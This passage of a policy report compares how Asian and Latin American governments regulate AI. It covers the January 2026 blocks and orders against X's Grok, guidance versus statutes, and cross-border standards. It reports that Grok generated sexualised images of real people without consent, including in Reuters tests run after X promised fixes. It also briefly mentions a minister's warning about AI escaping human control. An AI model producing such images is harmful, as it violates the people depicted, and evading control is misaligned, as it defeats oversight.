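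| Philippines | 16 January: block | Cybercrime Prevention Act of 2012 | Said Grok would stop manipulating images | 16 to 21 January |
| Brazil | 20 January: joint recommendation, with orders on 11 February | Statutes on data protection, consumers, children and the internet | Admitted failures in its policies, removed 5,300 posts and suspended 730 accounts | None |

India's MeitY moved first. The Wire (2026) reported that the ministry gave X's chief compliance officer 72 hours to report what the company had done. The ministry wrote that compliance with the IT Act and its rules was not optional, according to News On AIR (2026). According to Storyboard18's *After MeitY notice, X takes down obscene Grok content, deletes 600 accounts* (2026), the ministry also warned X that it could lose its safe harbour and demanded a technical review of Grok.

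Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, sent X and xAI two notices before Grok was restricted. According to the technology news site SoyaCincau (2026), it sent them on 3 and 8 January, and X replied on 7 and 9 January. X's safeguards depended largely on users reporting images after Grok had made them (Trajano, *Grok*, 2026). The communications minister, Fahmi Fadzil, found the replies inadequate and considered legal action, according to Bernama (2026). The restriction applied only to Grok, not to the rest of X.

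Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier. *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (Digital Policy Alert, 2026) traces the order to a 2020 regulation that requires private operators to ensure their systems do not contain or spread prohibited content. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) calls the two countries the first to take action. They were the first to block Grok, but MeitY had written to X eight days before Indonesia's block.

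In the Philippines, the information technology department (DICT) asked the telecoms regulator to block Grok within 24 hours, as SunStar's *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* reported. The regulator then issued a memorandum circular ordering all internet providers to comply, according to GMA News. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* found that Grok's own website stopped working but that people could still use the chatbot inside X, where the deepfakes were spreading.

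On 20 January, Brazil's ANPD, federal prosecutors (MPF) and national consumer secretariat (Senacon) sent X's Brazilian company a joint recommendation. They asked it to immediately stop Grok from making such images, set up a procedure within 30 days for deleting existing ones, report every month and assess the risks to personal data. They gave the company a week to respond.

X's defence concerned who had made the images. Dias reports that X's Brazilian company described @Grok as an account like any other user's and wrote that it had no technical or legal means of controlling a chatbot run by xAI. On that view, the images were third-party content, for which platforms have some legal protection. The three authorities disagreed, reasoning that X was a co-author because its own tool produced the pictures users requested. India's government has still not settled this question for chatbots in general.

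X also told the Brazilian authorities that on 20 January it had blocked all users worldwide from making non-consensual images of real people. On 11 February the authorities judged X's measures insufficient, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Data Protection Authority, Federal Public Prosecutor's Office, and National Consumer Secretariat* (2026). X had supplied no evidence that the measures worked, and the authorities' preliminary tests indicated that Grok was still producing the images. The ANPD and Senacon ordered X to fix the problem immediately and document the fix within five working days.

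### What moved the company

AI guidelines played no visible part in any of this. Indonesia's ethics circular is about firms that do AI programming, as xAI does, but the ministry relied on a regulation for online operators. Malaysia and India also had AI guidelines, but officials in both countries cited older statutes. Trajano thinks that Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines could act quickly because they already had the legal and technical tools from blocking pornography, gambling and illegal sales online.

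The statutes gave officials the power to act, but Malaysia's experience suggests that the loss of access did more to change X's behaviour. Two notices under section 233 produced replies that the minister rejected. Ten days after the restriction began, X's representatives met the ministry and the MCMC and confirmed that the safeguards were in place (Wong, 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). The Philippine secretary for information technology, Henry Aguda, explicitly promised to unblock Grok if xAI protected Filipinos, and added that "you can use us as a reference in other countries" (Gadget Pilipinas, *DICT Ready to Lift Grok AI Ban Following xAI Safety Pledges*).

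However, the timing makes it hard to credit any one government. In mid-January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people into revealing clothing, and that it would block the creation of such images wherever they were illegal. By then California's attorney general had also opened an investigation, according to LexisNexis, and X was probably responding to all of these pressures together.

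India and Brazil obtained concessions without a block, but X knew that both could impose one. India banned TikTok in 2020. Brazil's Supreme Court suspended X nationwide in August 2024, after Musk refused to remove accounts linked to an attempted coup, and took money from his satellite company Starlink to pay X's fines. X returned about 40 days later, once it had complied. A small country could not count on the same result, because a company that earns little there might leave.

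The concessions were also mostly promises. Philippine officials concluded that xAI had dealt with the problem after a technical assessment that took less than a week and drew on information from xAI (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026)). Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026) reported that the cybercrime agency would keep monitoring the app. In Indonesia, the senior official Alexander Sabar called X's written plan a basis for evaluation and threatened to restore the block if X broke the plan, according to ANTARA.

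Tests by journalists cast doubt on X's promises. Dias describes a Reuters investigation in which six reporters uploaded photographs of themselves in the second half of January and asked Grok for sexual or humiliating versions. Grok produced them in 29 of 43 attempts. This conflicts with X's assurance to Brazil that the block was worldwide. The tests do not show whether users in Manila or Kuala Lumpur could have done the same, because X had promised stricter limits where the images were illegal.

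### Routes from guidance to a sanction

Guidance can still lead to a penalty if a body with the power to impose one takes it up. Brazil's handling of Grok is the clearest recent example. The recommendation of 20 January was not binding, and the consumer group Idec compared it to "sending a polite letter to a forest fire". But it set out exactly what the authorities expected of X, and three weeks later the ANPD and Senacon ordered X to do much of what it recommended, with fines possible if X disobeyed.

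Data protection authorities are well placed to enforce AI guidance because many AI systems process personal data. Brazil's ANPD stopped Meta's AI training in 2024, and its fines have since grown. ANPD (2026) announced on 25 August that it had fined TikTok R$153.7 million (about $27 million) for failing to protect children's data. The fine was for breaches of the data law, so the agency did not need an AI guideline to justify it.

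A second way to enforce guidance is to threaten a platform's safe harbour, as MeitY did with X in January. The threat worked at least in part, but no Indian court appears to have removed a platform's protection over AI-made content. In the nearest precedent, which did not involve AI, the government told the Delhi High Court in July 2021 that Twitter (now X) had lost its safe harbour because it had not appointed the compliance officers that new rules required. Twitter appointed them within weeks, so the court never had to decide what the loss would mean.

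Regulators can also act through firms that need their permission to operate. The Philippine telecoms regulator had no direct power over xAI, but it could instruct the internet providers it supervises. Brazil's electoral court instead required X, under its rules for the 2026 campaign, to file a plan of the measures it would take to protect the election, and the plan covers Grok as well as the social network (X, 2026). Both examples depend on binding powers. There seems to be no public case of a central bank punishing a bank for ignoring an AI guideline, though this is weak evidence that the guidelines go unenforced, because supervisors usually criticise banks in private.

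A company's own rules can be used against it too. X's policies forbid sexual images of people who have not consented. The Brazilian authorities argued that a firm that publishes such a policy but tolerates breaches may be misleading its customers, which the Consumer Defence Code prohibits. This would matter for voluntary AI codes, because a firm that advertises its compliance with a code makes a claim that a consumer agency can check. No Brazilian court seems to have ruled on the argument in Grok's case.

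Procurement contracts are, on paper, a promising way to enforce AI guidelines, but there is no well-known case of a government in these countries using them this way. The closest is probably Smart Sampa, São Paulo's tender for a network of face-recognition cameras. The city's audit court, applying procurement law rather than an AI guideline, suspended the tender in December 2022. The city revised it, and the supplier ended up with different terms.

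Courts could also treat a guideline as evidence of reasonable care. If an Indian hospital relied on an untested program and missed a tumour, the patient's lawyer could cite the Indian Council of Medical Research's 2023 ethical guidelines for AI in health care. No court in India, Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia or the Philippines appears to have found a firm negligent on this basis. Colombia's Constitutional Court took a somewhat similar approach in August 2024, when it used international guidance to describe responsible practice while reviewing a ruling by a judge who had consulted ChatGPT. It did not annul the ruling on that basis or punish the judge.

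The remaining way to give guidance some force is informal pressure, such as a letter, a meeting or a minister's press conference. Officials in all five countries used it in January. It is the easiest method to use and the hardest to contest.

### How many firms comply

Nobody seems to have measured how many firms follow the voluntary AI guidance of India, Indonesia, Malaysia or Thailand. The best evidence comes from the United States. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the US government since 2023. The researchers divided each promise into specific actions and looked for public evidence that the company had taken them.

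The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI had the highest, at 83 per cent. Companies did worst on securing their models' weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. They averaged 17 per cent on this measure, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. The method measures disclosure, so a company that guards its weights well but never describes how would also score zero. These companies were among the most closely watched in the industry, whereas an Indonesian app developer has much less reason to show that it follows a ministry circular.

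Binding rules can fail in the same way when firms decide for themselves whether the rules apply. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to publish yearly bias audits of software that substantially helps them choose whom to hire. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and the required notices to applicants from 13. Some of the others may not use such software, but outsiders can't tell them apart from employers that break the law.

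Brazil offers a rough indication of how firms respond to a data regulator. By June 2026 the country's regulator, the ANPD, was considering penalties against 21 public bodies and companies that had not answered its orders to name a data protection officer and give the public a way to contact them, according to TeleSíntese's *ANPD avalia abrir processos sancionadores contra 21 entidades* (2026). Google and the food delivery company iFood were among the firms with matters outstanding. Complying with these binding orders took little more than a name and an address, far less work than following voluntary guidance on testing a model for bias.

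### Staff and money

Enforcement also depends on how many people a regulator can put on a case. None of these governments seems to publish what it spends on supervising AI, partly because data, telecoms, consumer and financial authorities share the work. The only available figures are for data protection, and they are small. India's rules of November 2025 give its Data Protection Board four members for a country of 1.4 billion people, and Indonesia has still not set up its data authority.

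Brazil has done more. A provisional measure made the ANPD a regulatory agency and created 200 specialist posts, and Congress made the measure permanent law on 25 February 2026, according to ANPD's *Relatório Anual Circunstanciado*. The agency has also gained duties under a law on children's safety online, which took effect in March 2026, and under two decrees of May 2026 on criminal content and on the protection of women online. One of the decrees bans the use of AI to create or alter intimate images of other people.

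To enforce that ban, ANPD (2026) planned to question the makers of apps that can produce such images. It would first ask app stores how often Brazilians had downloaded each suspect app between April and July, then write to enough app makers to cover 95 per cent of those downloads. Derechos Digitales, a civil society group, supplied information for the first list of apps. To save time, the agency asked firms to answer "yes" or "no" with a short explanation where possible.

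This is a sensible way to use a small staff, since a few apps probably account for most of the harm. But it leaves the agency dependent on what firms write about themselves, and X's letters in January show how unreliable those accounts can be. The work is also late. The board's timetable scheduled the monitoring for June and July 2026, but officials signed the plan on 20 August and expected to finish by November.

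Money for testing may matter even more than money for lawyers. The ANPD could contradict X in January because its staff could open Grok, request a picture and look at the result. Checking whether a bank's credit model treats women fairly takes access to the model, thousands of past applications and a statistician. A regulator that has none of these has to accept the bank's own assessment.

### Orders without a hearing

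Critics of informal enforcement object that officials can punish a firm, and cut off its users, before anyone has tested the case. Aguda told reporters in January that the nature of the content meant the Philippine government did not need to ask X's permission or give it notice (The Global Filipino Magazine's *PH gov’t moves to block Grok as officials flag deepfake risks*). His department relied on the Cybercrime Prevention Act, but in 2014 the Supreme Court struck down section 19 of that Act, which had let the justice department block online material without a court order (*Disini v Secretary of Justice*). The telecoms regulator may have other powers over internet providers. Even so, the legal basis for blocking a whole service under this Act is uncertain, and xAI had little reason to spend months in court over a ban that lasted five days.

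Courts in some other countries have given officials more discretion. In 2021, Indonesia's Constitutional Court rejected a petition that would have required the government to issue a written decision before blocking online content. In India, X sued over Sahyog, a government portal through which officials send takedown notices directly to platforms. The Karnataka High Court dismissed the case in September 2025, and X appealed.

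The objection concerns users as well as the rights of a large foreign company. People in Malaysia who used Grok for homework or translation lost it for 12 days without being consulted. Secrecy also makes the bargain hard to judge. X's written commitments to Indonesia do not seem to be public, so Indonesians cannot check whether it has kept them. Brazil's government, by contrast, posted on its website a letter that X had marked confidential, which is how outsiders learned what the company had admitted.

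Grok was producing 190 images a minute, and waiting for a full hearing would let a great deal of harm happen first, so a short emergency block is defensible. The procedure that follows is what matters. Malaysia's was better than the Philippines' because the MCMC named the legal provision, gave X two chances to reply and blocked only Grok. Brazil's was the fullest because the authorities gave written reasons that a court could review, but it was the slowest of the five, and Grok stayed available throughout.

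### Whether older law is enough

Trajano concludes from the January bans that governments can regulate AI meaningfully before they have a comprehensive framework. The record gives her considerable support. Governments with no AI statute dealt with a new product within three weeks of its first abuses and got a foreign company to change it, at least partly. Brazil's AI bill would not have sped up the response, because the same agencies would have enforced it.

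The main objection is that older law acts after the harm. The estimate of 3 million images covers 11 days ending on 8 January, two days before Indonesia imposed the first block. Deleting an image afterwards does not remove the copies. Mariana Valente, a law professor whom Dias interviewed, notes that Brazilian law does not expressly require firms to assess and test such a tool before launch. She and another scholar, Yasmin Curzi, want the AI bill to classify image generators without basic filters as an excessive risk.

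This objection is sound, but it concerns a law's content more than its age. The Brazilian authorities pointed out that the Consumer Defence Code of 1990 already obliges suppliers to prevent harm as well as to pay for it. Brazil's new law on children online, which is not an AI statute, requires reasonable protective measures from the design stage. Vietnam has an AI statute, but its high-risk list does not include general chatbots, so the maker of a tool like Grok would not need a conformity assessment there before launch. A duty to test before release would help, and a legislature could put it in an AI statute or a more general law, but someone would also have to enforce it. In late November 2026 the ANPD, the justice ministry and the federal police were still checking platforms' safeguards against AI-made child abuse images while reports of abuse rose, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Brasil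 cobra plataformas para barrar criação de imagens de violência sexual infantil* (2026).

The other objection is harder to answer. Grok's images were public, so victims, journalists and officials could all see them and recognise the offence. Someone turned down for a job by a scoring program may never learn that a program was involved, and the laws that might protect that person are mostly enforced only after a complaint.

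Regulators can apply older laws to hidden AI systems when they investigate. In Paraná, a state in southern Brazil, public schools have used face recognition on their pupils. Queiroz (2026), in *Paraná pode ser punido pela ANPD em meio à privatização da Celepar*, reports that Brazil's data protection authority (ANPD) found five irregularities under the country's data law. The state had no adequate legal basis for the technology, had not shown that it was secure or useful, and had obstructed the investigation. The agency's technical note on this one system in one state ran to 52 pages. The agency can order the schools to stop but cannot fine them, because the data law exempts public bodies.

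Guidance is harder still to enforce against unsafe general-purpose models. If a model can help someone write malware, a regulator has nothing to see until a person uses it that way, and cybercrime laws then apply to that person. Blocking the model would not help much either if the developer had published its weights, since anyone who had downloaded them could run it offline.

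## Why governments start with guidance and when they turn to statutes

In these countries, how long a text lasted had little to do with how binding it was. Unenforceable guidance may stay in use for years, and a statute may last only weeks after taking effect.

### How long the texts have lasted

The table lists 17 of the main texts by date. The last column shows how long each text was in use, up to early December 2026 or until the government revised or replaced it. For binding rules, the count starts on the day they took effect.

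| Text | Issued | Issuer | Binding? | Fate | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil: first AI resolution for courts | August 2020 | National Justice Council | Yes | Replaced by Resolution 615 in 2025 | More than 4 years |
| Brazil: AI Strategy | April 2021 | Science ministry | No | Apparently never withdrawn | 68 months |
| Thailand: guidelines for executives | 2023 | ETDA | No | In use | About 3 years |
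| Indonesia: ethics circular | 19 December 2023 | Communications ministry | No | In use | Almost 36 months |
| Brazil: campaign deepfake rules | 27 February 2024 | Electoral court | Yes | Revised in March 2026 | 24 months |
| India: advisory on untested models | 1 March 2024 | MeitY | No | Replaced | 14 days |
| India: replacement advisory | 15 March 2024 | MeitY | No | Apparently in use; binding rules took over labelling in 2026 | Almost 33 months |
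| Vietnam: Decision 1290 | June 2024 | Science ministry | No | Overtaken by the AI Law | About 21 months |
| Malaysia: AI guidelines | 20 September 2024 | Science ministry | No | In use | 26 months |
| Philippines: Advisory 2024-04 | 19 December 2024 | Privacy commission | Mostly not | In use | Almost 24 months |
| Vietnam: Chapter IV of the digital technology law | June 2025 | National Assembly | Yes | Annulled on 1 March 2026 | 2 months |
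| India: AI Governance Guidelines | 5 November 2025 | MeitY | No | In use | 13 months |
| Vietnam: AI Law | 10 December 2025 | National Assembly | Yes | In force | 9 months |
| Indonesia: ethics regulation | Draft of 27 January 2026 | President | It would be | Apparently never signed | None |
| India: labelling rules | 10 February 2026 | MeitY | Yes | In force | 9 months |
| South Africa: draft AI policy | April 2026 | Communications department | No | Withdrawn within weeks | None |
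| Philippines: Executive Order 131 | 12 November 2026 | President | Yes, on departments | In force | Under a month |

The nine guidance texts have been in use for a median of 26 months, which is a minimum because seven are still in use. The median for the six binding texts is nine months, but this comparison favors guidance because four of the binding texts took effect only in 2026.

A government has little reason to repeal a text that burdens no one. Brazil's AI Strategy remained in place after the Bolsonaro government that wrote it left office, and Indonesia's circular remained in place through a change of president and the renaming of its ministry. India's letter of 1 March 2024, the only guidance text in the table meant to stop firms from launching a product, lasted the shortest time.

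These cases show that guidance can last and that a statute can be short-lived, but they are not a sound basis for estimating how likely a given guideline is to survive. Most of these states are in the sample because they began with guidance, and they did not act independently. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok reached all of them at about the same time, and the Southeast Asian states share a voluntary regional guide. Only Vietnam has moved from AI guidance to an AI statute in force.

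### The reasons for starting with guidance

The obvious attraction of guidance is speed, since one office can sign a letter. India's MeitY sent its March 2024 letter within about a week of the dispute over Gemini. Most of that advantage disappears once a ministry consults the public and waits for other ministries to agree, as India and Indonesia did. India's guidelines took about two years, while Vietnam's assembly passed two statutes on AI within six months of each other. A binding order can also be quick, as Brazil's data authority showed with Meta.

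Officials also cite uncertainty about the technology. Krishnan, India's IT secretary, told Kumar in July 2026 that he and his minister had always meant to look at AI regulation "when the time is right". Uncertainty is a good reason to choose a text that is easy to revise, but it doesn't explain why the text should not be binding in the meantime. In February 2024, Brazil's electoral court knew no more than MeitY about how deepfakes would develop, but it banned them from campaigns and revised the rules two years later. There is also no clear point at which the uncertainty ends, as MeitY's late consultation paper suggests.

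Indonesia, which still has no data protection authority, fits the explanation that governments start with guidance because they lack trained regulators. In Antara News' *Minister highlights urgency of specific AI laws for Indonesia* (2026), the communications minister, Meutya Hafid, says that her ministry is "not in a position to regulate the entire sector", though she may have meant its legal remit as much as its staff. She plans a broad presidential regulation under which the authorities in ten priority fields, from food security to housing, would write their own detailed rules.

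Vietnam passed an AI law despite the same shortage of trained staff, and the law took effect months before the rules and the portal it depended on. Good guidance also takes trained people, such as the staff of Thailand's advice clinic for organisations that use AI, so a ministry without them will probably write poor guidelines as well as poor laws.

In early December, Indonesia's House of Representatives approved a priority list of 64 bills for 2027 (Faisol, *DPR Setuju 64 RUU Masuk Dalam Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, Siap Dibahas*, 2026). The list includes the AI bill that parliament's Commission I asked for in November (Liputan6, *64 RUU Masuk Prolegnas Prioritas 2027, dari AI sampai Pemilu*, 2026). The bill therefore won't have to wait on the medium-term list, but it now competes with 63 others, and the House seldom finishes its annual list.

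Brazil's Congress also has a crowded agenda. Besides the proposals attached to the main AI bill, Senado Notícias mentions separate bills on AI in the public sector and on using AI to monitor men who abuse women. Yet without an AI statute, Brazil's regulators and courts have mostly issued binding rules rather than guidance. A crowded agenda explains India's case even less well, because its Parliament passed the online gaming bill in two days. The delay there is in the ministry, which has not yet published its consultation paper, let alone a bill.

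Competition for investment explains some of the caution. Juwita reported that Indonesia wants its draft regulations to attract money for talent and infrastructure. But Vietnam and Kazakhstan also wanted investors, and both passed statutes. Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, promised both an AI bill and openness to foreign trade in one speech, according to Awani. Ministers fear losing investment, but that fear may not be well founded, since nobody seems to have shown that a company entered or left any of these countries because of its AI rules.

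No minister cites keeping control as a reason for preferring guidance, so the evidence for this motive is indirect. Under Indonesia's draft roadmap, ministries and regional governments are to adopt AI "especially in the president's priority programs" (Widianto 2026, *Indonesia plans to embed AI in key programs*). One of these programs is a $15 billion free-meals scheme. A president who can change the roadmap with a signature has little reason to hand the subject to parliament. In the Philippines the new AI council reports directly to the president, and in India the IT minister chairs the coordinating group.

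A statute can give the executive more control than guidance does. Vietnam's Prime Minister decides which systems count as high-risk, and no court can annul the list. A government that wants to keep control will prefer broad texts, and a framework law can be as broad as a guideline while also letting officials suspend a product.

These reasons are strongest when a ministry issues its first letter or circular. They are much weaker if that document is still the main AI text three years later, because the ministry has had time to learn, consult and hire.

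### What pushed states towards statutes

Ministers mention deepfakes more than any other harm. Announcing the consultation paper in October 2026, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, called them a "nuisance which can cause huge problems in society" (The New Indian Express' *AI regulation framework in a month, safety and deepfakes key focus* (2026)). But Indian officials had worried about deepfakes since 2023, and binding labelling rules had been in force for eight months when he spoke, so deepfakes cannot fully explain why he wanted a law then. They explain more if the government wants to reach the makers of deepfake tools, since the labelling rules work mainly by threatening platforms with the loss of their safe harbour.

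Cyber risk is the newer pressure to legislate. Krishnan made his July remarks at a cyber security event, where he also said that the government had asked Google and Apple to remove three Chinese apps from their stores. According to Kumar, people had misused the apps to disable battery-powered vehicles remotely, and viral videos showed stranded electric rickshaw drivers. Krishnan did not describe the apps as AI, and officials needed no new law to make the request. Still, the case shows that the ministry was concerned about cyber risk when it began to discuss a new law.

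Gobind, a Malaysian minister, cited reports by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, when he warned parliament on 28 October about AI systems that escape human control. Two weeks later, CNN Indonesia's *Antisipasi Serangan Agen AI, Komdigi Siapkan Regulasi* (2026) reported that Indonesia's digital ministry was working with the national cyber agency and preparing rules on attacks by AI agents. Older laws on data, consumers and online content are a poor fit for such problems because the problems begin with a model's developer, while the laws mostly concern firms that use a model or host its output.

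The limit on penalties matters most in Indonesia, where a presidential regulation cannot create a crime and the ministry already plans to follow it with a statute. Vietnam also needed a statute for its rule on compensation without fault. But a statute only makes penalties possible. Vietnam's AI law still seems to lack fines, whereas Brazil's data authority has fined TikTok heavily under a law that does not mention AI.

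Rivalry with neighbours seems to be more an argument for AI statutes than a cause of them. In November, CNN Indonesia's *Komisi I Usul RUU AI Masuk Prolegnas di DPR* (2026) reported that Commission I presented the AI bill as a response to digital change. But the commission's deputy chair, Dave Laksono, cited Malaysia and Singapore as examples, and both rely mainly on guidance. Vietnam, the neighbour that has an AI statute, would have been a stronger example.

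Ministers also want legal authority of their own. MeitY learned in 2024 that an advisory letter has little force without it, and its draft Rule 3(4) is an attempt to make its advisories binding without a new statute. The method Krishnan described in July, "making new rules under the existing laws", can go only as far as the IT Act allows.

In Malaysia, the communications minister and his regulator used the communications statute to deal with Grok. The AI bill belongs to Gobind's digital ministry and would probably give that ministry powers it lacks. This would help explain why the government still wants an AI law even though it got what it wanted on Grok in three weeks.

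In June, Meutya cited the government's blocking of the World app in 2025, after Indonesians had queued to have their eyes scanned for money, as a sign that the country needed a clear legal framework. But the government managed to block the app without one. A new rule could still make clear in advance whether the next company may pay people for such scans, which the block did not do.

### Whether soft law hardens

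Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), rate international legal arrangements by how strongly they bind the parties, how precise they are, and how far they let a court or other body interpret them. Soft law is weak on at least one of these. Abbott and Snidal argue that governments may choose it because it is easier to negotiate, restricts them less and lets them learn before they commit themselves. Soft law sometimes leads to hard law, but it can also be the better arrangement in its own right.

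According to the hardening account, guidance lets officials find out which duties firms can meet, and lets firms get used to those duties, before a legislature makes them compulsory. In 1989 two United Nations bodies introduced a voluntary procedure under which countries could refuse imports of listed hazardous chemicals, and the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 made it binding. Similarly, India issued voluntary guidelines on corporate social responsibility in 2009, and its Companies Act of 2013 required large companies to spend 2 per cent of their profits on social causes or explain why they had not.

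On the substitute account, guidance gives people most of what they want from a law, so demand for one fades. Britain's code on company takeovers ran from 1968 to 2006 without a statute behind it, because firms that ignored it risked being shut out of the City of London. Gregory Shaffer and Mark Pollack add in *Hard vs. Soft Law* (2010) that where interests conflict, one side may promote soft law to weaken hard law. The Philippine order of November 2026 might have that effect unintentionally, since it creates much of what the pending bills propose.

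Guidance hardens into law only if a later binding rule keeps its content. Labelling in India is the clearest case. MeitY asked for labels by letter in March 2024 and made them compulsory 23 months later, although by a delegated rule and not a statute. Vietnam also issued guidance before passing a law, but less of the content carried over. Decision 1290 gave developers nine general principles, while the risk classes in the AI law draw more on the EU's act.

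Indonesia's circular has lasted almost three years because drafting its replacement is slow. In the month the circular was signed, the ministry promised to replace it and has been trying to do so since, and nobody claims that it is enough. Banking is a better example of guidance substituting for a statute, because supervisors can already give banks binding orders and a new statute would add less.

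Governments seem to legislate faster against harm that voters and politicians can see than against harm inside a personnel department. The need for legislation is greatest for software that sorts job applicants, since no sector regulator supervises it in most of these countries. Yet India and Brazil wrote their firmest AI rules about deepfakes, and Vietnam left recruitment software off its high-risk list. Three years is also too short a time to tell whether guidance will permanently replace legislation or slowly become law. The British takeover code operated for 38 years before it gained a statutory basis, and for most of that time it would have looked like a permanent alternative to law.

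### Fragile statutes and durable guidelines

The AI chapter of a Vietnamese statute lasted two months before the country's assembly annulled it, the shortest time for any binding text that these states have replaced. The AI law that replaced it has lasted longer, but the government's decree and list have since changed which systems the law covers and when firms must comply, so firms cannot learn their current obligations from the statute alone.

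A statute can also have little effect for years if its implementing rules come late, as happened with Peru's AI law and India's data protection act. In the meantime, a company may get more practical direction from a guideline than from the law.

A guideline can outlast the government that wrote it if people build it into arrangements that do not depend on ministers. In 2003 a group of banks adopted the Equator Principles, voluntary rules on the social and environmental risks of large projects. The banks write these rules into their loan agreements, so a dam builder who ignores them can be in default whichever government is in office. AI guidance could last in the same way through technical standards such as ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for managing AI within an organisation, which auditors can use to certify firms.

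Some governments are producing material that firms could use in this way. Malaysia's digital ministry is developing an ethics code and a standards platform to support its bill, Awani reports, and both could stay in use if the bill were delayed again. Indonesia's creative economy ministry was drafting its own AI guidelines in July 2026, while the presidential regulations were still unsigned, according to Antara News' *Indonesia drafts AI guidelines for creative economy sectors* (2026). A film studio could copy such guidelines into its contracts with actors and writers. There is little sign so far that firms in these countries have done this on any scale.

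Public rules written into a contract protect only the people who sign it. An actor might be able to enforce a clause about cloned voices, but a job applicant whom a program rejects has no such contract. The rules also go out of date unless the contract refers to the latest version of the guideline. A five-year software contract from 2025 that quotes that year's guidance would still hold the supplier to it in 2030, even if the ministry had rewritten the guidance or a statute had set stricter requirements.

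## Whether the rules of different states fit together

The rules of different states can fit together in three ways. States may share principles, such as transparency. They may share technical standards, so that one test or document is useful in several countries. Or one state may legally recognise another's checks, so that a firm doesn't have to repeat them. If an auditor in Jakarta certifies a company under ISO/IEC 42001, a customer in São Paulo can read the certificate and know roughly what it means, but no authority in either country has to accept it. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam have made much progress on shared principles and a little on shared standards, but have hardly begun on legal recognition.

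### Shared principles

Brazil has signed up to the OECD's AI Principles, the oldest of the common texts. In June 2019 the G20, which includes India, Indonesia and Brazil, endorsed principles drawn from them. Vietnam belongs to neither group.

The guide that matters most to Indonesian and Vietnamese firms comes from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN). Its ministers agreed in February 2023 to write the *ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics* and endorsed it a year later. The voluntary guide has seven principles, and much of its structure follows a framework that Singapore first published in 2019. Its most practical advice is about human supervision. A firm estimates how likely a wrong decision is and how much harm it would do, then chooses whether a person should approve each decision, watch and step in if needed, or leave the system alone. An annex provides a template for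 assessing risk. A January 2025 supplement on generative AI, which also follows a Singaporean text, covers incident reports, testing and ways to trace where content came from.

The G7 group of rich democracies began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. Its code of conduct lists 11 actions for organisations that develop the most advanced AI systems, such as testing models before release and publishing their limitations. Few firms in Indonesia or Vietnam build such models, so the code is useful to their governments mainly as a standard for the companies they buy from. Indonesia attended the second forum of the process's Friends Group, a wider circle of supporting governments, in Tokyo on 16 March 2026. Batam News Asia reports that Indonesia called there for common standards for trustworthy AI and for help to developing countries.

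States agree less on principles than these lists suggest. India's final guidelines dropped the privacy principle that was in the earlier draft, although India had endorsed a G20 text that covers privacy. Indonesia's nine values include inclusivity but not, by name, fairness, which is a principle in the ASEAN guide. Governments can accept such differences because endorsing a list of principles commits them to very little.

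### Standards and mappings

India and Brazil have adopted ISO/IEC 42001 as a national standard. To certify a company, an auditor checks how it manages AI, for example whether somebody is responsible for each system and whether staff assess risks and keep records. The auditor does not certify that any particular model is accurate or fair, so a lender could hold a valid certificate while its model refused women whose income and repayment history matched those of the men it accepted. The EU does not treat the certificate as proof of compliance with its AI Act, and European standards bodies have been writing a separate standard for that purpose.

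Governments can also publish a mapping, often called a crosswalk, between their frameworks. In October 2023 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published one between two voluntary frameworks, Singapore's AI Verify, which is a set of tests and process checks, and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. It matches the checks in AI Verify to the NIST outcomes they support. For example, a firm that has recorded who can override its model can look up which NIST outcome the record helps to demonstrate. Singapore later published a similar mapping to ISO/IEC 42001.

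A mapping saves a firm paperwork, but it doesn't oblige a regulator to accept anything. India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam do not seem to have published official mappings of their own texts. India's *sutras* and Indonesia's values would be hard to map, because neither list breaks down into checks that a firm could pass or fail. Vietnam's duties for high-risk systems would be much easier to map.

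### Recognition of another state's checks

States commonly recognise each other's testing of physical goods. Under a 2002 agreement, ASEAN governments accept test reports on electrical equipment from an agreed list of laboratories, so a Malaysian manufacturer does not have to pay to have the same rice cooker tested again in Thailand.

India, Indonesia, Brazil and Vietnam appear to have no arrangement for recognising one another's assessments of AI systems, and there is little yet for them to recognise. Vietnam is the only one of the four whose law requires a conformity assessment for AI, and providers can assess most of its 46 high-risk systems themselves, so a foreign regulator that accepted an assessment would usually be relying on the provider's own word. Article 39 of the EU's AI Act lets testing bodies in other countries certify systems for the European market if the EU has an agreement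 with their government. None of the four seems to have such an agreement for AI.

### What Vietnam and Brazil took from the EU

The EU's act has probably done more than any voluntary text to make the rules of Vietnam and Brazil resemble each other. Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*, a law firm's note, describes much of the Vietnamese law's conceptual content as taken from the EU's. The clearest example is the definition of an AI system, which both laws describe as a machine-based system that works with varying autonomy, can adapt after deployment, and infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The EU had taken most of that wording from the OECD. Vietnam also borrowed the EU's distinction between providers and deployers, its conformity assessment and its machine-readable marks on synthetic content.

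Vietnam's departures from the EU's rules determine how many firms have serious duties. The EU's list of high-risk uses includes recruitment software and most systems that assess a person's creditworthiness, even when a bank officer signs the decision. Vietnam's list leaves out recruitment and covers only larger loans that no officer approves. The EU also regulates general-purpose models directly, which Vietnam's assembly decided against. Vietnam is stricter on compensation because it has a no-fault rule for high-risk systems, whereas the European Commission abandoned its proposal for AI liability rules in 2025.

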